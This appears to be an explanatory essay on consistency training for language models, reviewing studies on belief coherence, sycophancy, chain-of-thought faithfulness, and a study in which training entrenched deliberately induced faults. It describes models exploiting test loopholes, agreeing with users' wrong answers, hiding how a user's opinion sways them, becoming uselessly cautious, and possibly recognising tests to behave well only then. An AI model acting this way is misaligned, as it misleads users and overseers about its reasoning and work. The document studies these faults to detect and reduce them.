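Betz and Richardson trained small language models towards a coherent set of beliefs in some of the earlier work on this idea. According to DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, they suspected that models contradict themselves because they combine the views of many authors. The views can be inconsistent together even if every author is consistent:

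| | Must return the change | The cases are alike | Must return the headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | yes | yes | yes |
| Second author | yes | no | no |
| Third author | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

As a remedy, they had a model write down its beliefs and what follows from them, then trained it on that text. This substantially reduced the inconsistencies but didn't always remove them all. They loosely compare this method to reflective equilibrium.

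Pres and colleagues propose a more general method. Developers usually train a model by scoring each answer separately. Pres and colleagues would also score its answers to related inputs together. If *L*(*θ*) is the usual objective for a model with weights *θ*, training would maximise

*L*(*θ*) + *λ* × E[*φ*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ)]

Here the *x*'s are the related inputs, the *y*'s are the model's answers, and *λ* sets how much consistency counts. The function *φ* is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. The test for consistency often has the form "if the inputs have relation *R*, the answers must have relation *S*". For the shop cases, *R* is the bridge claim that they don't differ in any relevant way, and *S* is that the verdicts match. If *R* is false, *φ* is 0 whatever the model answers.

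Developers could instead allow only consistent answers, or find the nearest consistent pattern of answers and train the model towards it. In practice, they often sample answers, keep the consistent ones and train on those. Pres and colleagues show that several existing methods fit the same framework:

| Aim | What the developer compares | What consistency requires |
|---|---|---|
| Less deference to users | The same question with different user opinions | The same answer |
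| Factual consistency | Statements that contradict each other | Opposite verdicts |
| Calibration | A stated chance of being right and repeated answers | The stated chance matches the success rate |
| Faithful reasoning | The original question and one that changes a factor the model called decisive | The answer changes as the reasoning implies |
| Self-improvement | The model's answer and its own rating of it | Answers with higher ratings become more likely |

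Training can remove a mismatch between a model's description of its behaviour and the behaviour itself by changing either one. Suppose the model says that customers must give up any gain from a mistake, but lets one customer keep the headphones. Training could make the model state a narrower rule, which Pres and colleagues call self-description, or change its verdict, which they call self-alignment.

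They consider the objection that this only moves the difficulty into specifying *φ*. They reply that people and models can recognise whether two answers are consistent more easily than they can produce good answers. This is convincing for paraphrases, but much less so for the change and headphones cases, where people may disagree about *R* itself.

Their own rule for factual consistency shows how easy it is to get such a relation wrong. It requires opposite verdicts on statements that contradict each other, although both can be false. In their example, a developer teaches a model the invented fact that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, which they treat as contradicting the claim that the Meiji era was feudal. Both claims are false, but the rule would penalise a model that said so before being taught the invented fact.

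Pres and colleagues also accept that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming uselessly cautious, and suggest combining consistency training with the usual training for helpfulness. They leave open how often such training would make models too rigid. A more speculative worry is that extreme consistency might encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise tests and behave well only during them. They answer that developers would still need to test for deception, and that models that can reliably describe their own behaviour should be easier to oversee. They don't argue for perfect consistency, and Pres also co-wrote the paper by Stenseke and colleagues arguing that inconsistency can be justified.

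### When training strengthens a fault

Training a model on its own majority answers strengthens whichever answer is already more common. Suppose it answers "must return it" 70% of the time. The developer repeatedly draws three answers and trains the model to give the majority answer from each draw. The rate rises to 78% after one round, 88% after two and 96% after three. The share of "may keep it" falls from 30% to 4%, even if that is the right answer.

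In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven training methods on 108 models with deliberately induced faults. Some models exploited loopholes in tests, some confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and others behaved badly in many areas after narrow training on bad advice, such as risky financial tips. The researchers applied each method, trained the models on the result, and measured the faults again.

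Training usually reduced loophole-seeking and the broader bad behaviour. The most successful methods reduced the first in 80% of runs and the second in about 75%. But every method was more likely to increase agreement with wrong answers than to reduce it, and such agreement fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. These figures show how often a fault became rarer or more common, but not the size of the change.

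Africa and Mani suggest that this kind of training tends to remove unstable faults and strengthen stable ones. They also prove that if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be faulty, generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score makes faults more common, and that choosing from more answers makes this worse. However, their tests show that training on the model's own answers, without selecting among them, explains much of the improvement, so some of the benefit may have little to do with consistency.

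### Training the explanation

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model to write reasoning from which a reader can predict its other answers. The method has five steps:

1. **Create pairs of questions.** One version might include a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the other leave it out. In a separate set of experiments, a language model writes a related question instead.
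2. **Ask the model both questions.** The researchers record its answers and its reasoning for the original.
3. **Predict the second answer.** Another model, the simulator, tries to predict it from the first question, answer and reasoning. If it succeeds, the reasoning counts as faithful. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, as a baseline.
4. **Rewrite misleading reasoning.** The original model has up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly.
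5. **Train on the results.** Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

If *r*⁺ and *y*⁺ are the faithful reasoning and its answer, and *r*⁻ and *y*⁻ the unfaithful ones, training minimises

−*R* log *p*(*r*⁺, *y*⁺ | *x*) − 0.4 × *R* log(1 − *p*(*r*⁻, *y*⁻ | *x*) + *ε*)

In this formula, *R* is a weight that depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, and *ε* is a small number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

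The method worked well for cues. On logic questions, training raised the share of cue-changed answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A combined measure of detections and false alarms improved by 31 to 48 percentage points across four sets of questions, including moral and legal ones, but by only 4 points in a separate test with cues that argued against an answer, such as a note calling it incorrect.

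In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving for breakfast, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. The model agrees with the user both before and after training. After training, it also writes that it would have judged the act unacceptable but is adjusting its answer to match the user's opinion.

The gains were much smaller for related questions, which more closely resemble the cases of the change and the headphones. On moral questions about what is justified, reading the reasoning improved the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points before training and 3 points afterwards. On everyday moral questions and legal ones, accuracy rose only because the answers became easier to predict without the reasoning. Training on cues also didn't improve predictions on related questions, so a model trained to mention a user's influence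 may not explain how it would judge the headphones.

### When the bridge claim is false

Suppose a model answers "must return it" 95% of the time about the change and 10% about the headphones. Suppose also that both tendencies are right, because an assistant would have to pay for the change but a large retailer can absorb the loss of the headphones. A developer who thinks only the mistake matters adds a penalty whenever two sampled verdicts differ, which they initially do 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). The penalty disappears only if the model always gives the same verdict in both cases, so training that raises the consistency score from 14% to 100% has to turn one right verdict into a wrong one.

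The constraint also doesn't determine which verdict to revise, since "must return it" in both cases satisfies it as well as "may keep it" in both. In a simple model of training, each step adjusts the log-odds of the two verdicts separately, in the direction that reduces the average penalty fastest. If the model initially answers "must return it" at a rate of 0.95 for the change and 0.10 for the headphones, the log-odds for the headphones rise about twice as fast as those for the change fall, and the model eventually requires both customers to return their gains. With rates of 0.90 and 0.05, the log-odds for the change fall faster, and the model eventually lets both customers keep them. Lowering both initial rates by 5 points therefore reverses the outcome, even though the cases are the same.

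The same penalty also discourages a model from treating a question as open. If either answer is permissible and the model gives each one half the time, its sampled verdicts on two cases will differ half the time, even though it treats the cases alike. Comparing how often the model gives a particular verdict in each case avoids this problem, but it would still erase a correct distinction. In the first example, both rates would become about 0.78.

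A developer can estimate when enforcing agreement is worthwhile. Let *b* be the probability that the bridge claim is true, and *d* the probability that training then corrects the wrong verdict instead of spoiling the right one. Assume that if the claim is false, both original verdicts were right. Enforcing agreement then changes the expected number of wrong verdicts in the pair by

1 − 2*bd*

Enforcing agreement therefore helps only if *bd* is greater than 1/2. If she is 80% confident in the bridge claim, training must move the verdicts in the right direction more than 62.5% of the time. If training is equally likely to move them in either direction, enforcing agreement doesn't help even when the bridge claim is certain.

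Combining consistency with the usual training can indicate which answer should change if the usual training includes reliable answers to some of the cases. Some methods also decide this by treating the model's answer to one version of a question as correct. For example, they train a model to give the same answer when a user states an opinion as it gives when the user doesn't. That makes sense if the opinion is irrelevant, but neither the change case nor the headphones case is a neutral version of the other.

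The developer could also let *S* include a justified distinction, so that different verdicts aren't penalized if the model names a difference and applies it in further cases. This would protect the distinction about who bears the loss, though she would have to check that the model doesn't learn to cite a trivial difference to excuse every mismatch. She should also hold out from training some pairs whose verdicts *ought* to differ, such as £10 given by mistake and £10 given as a birthday present. If the model starts telling customers to return birthday presents, she should reduce *λ* or remove the bridge claims that caused the change.
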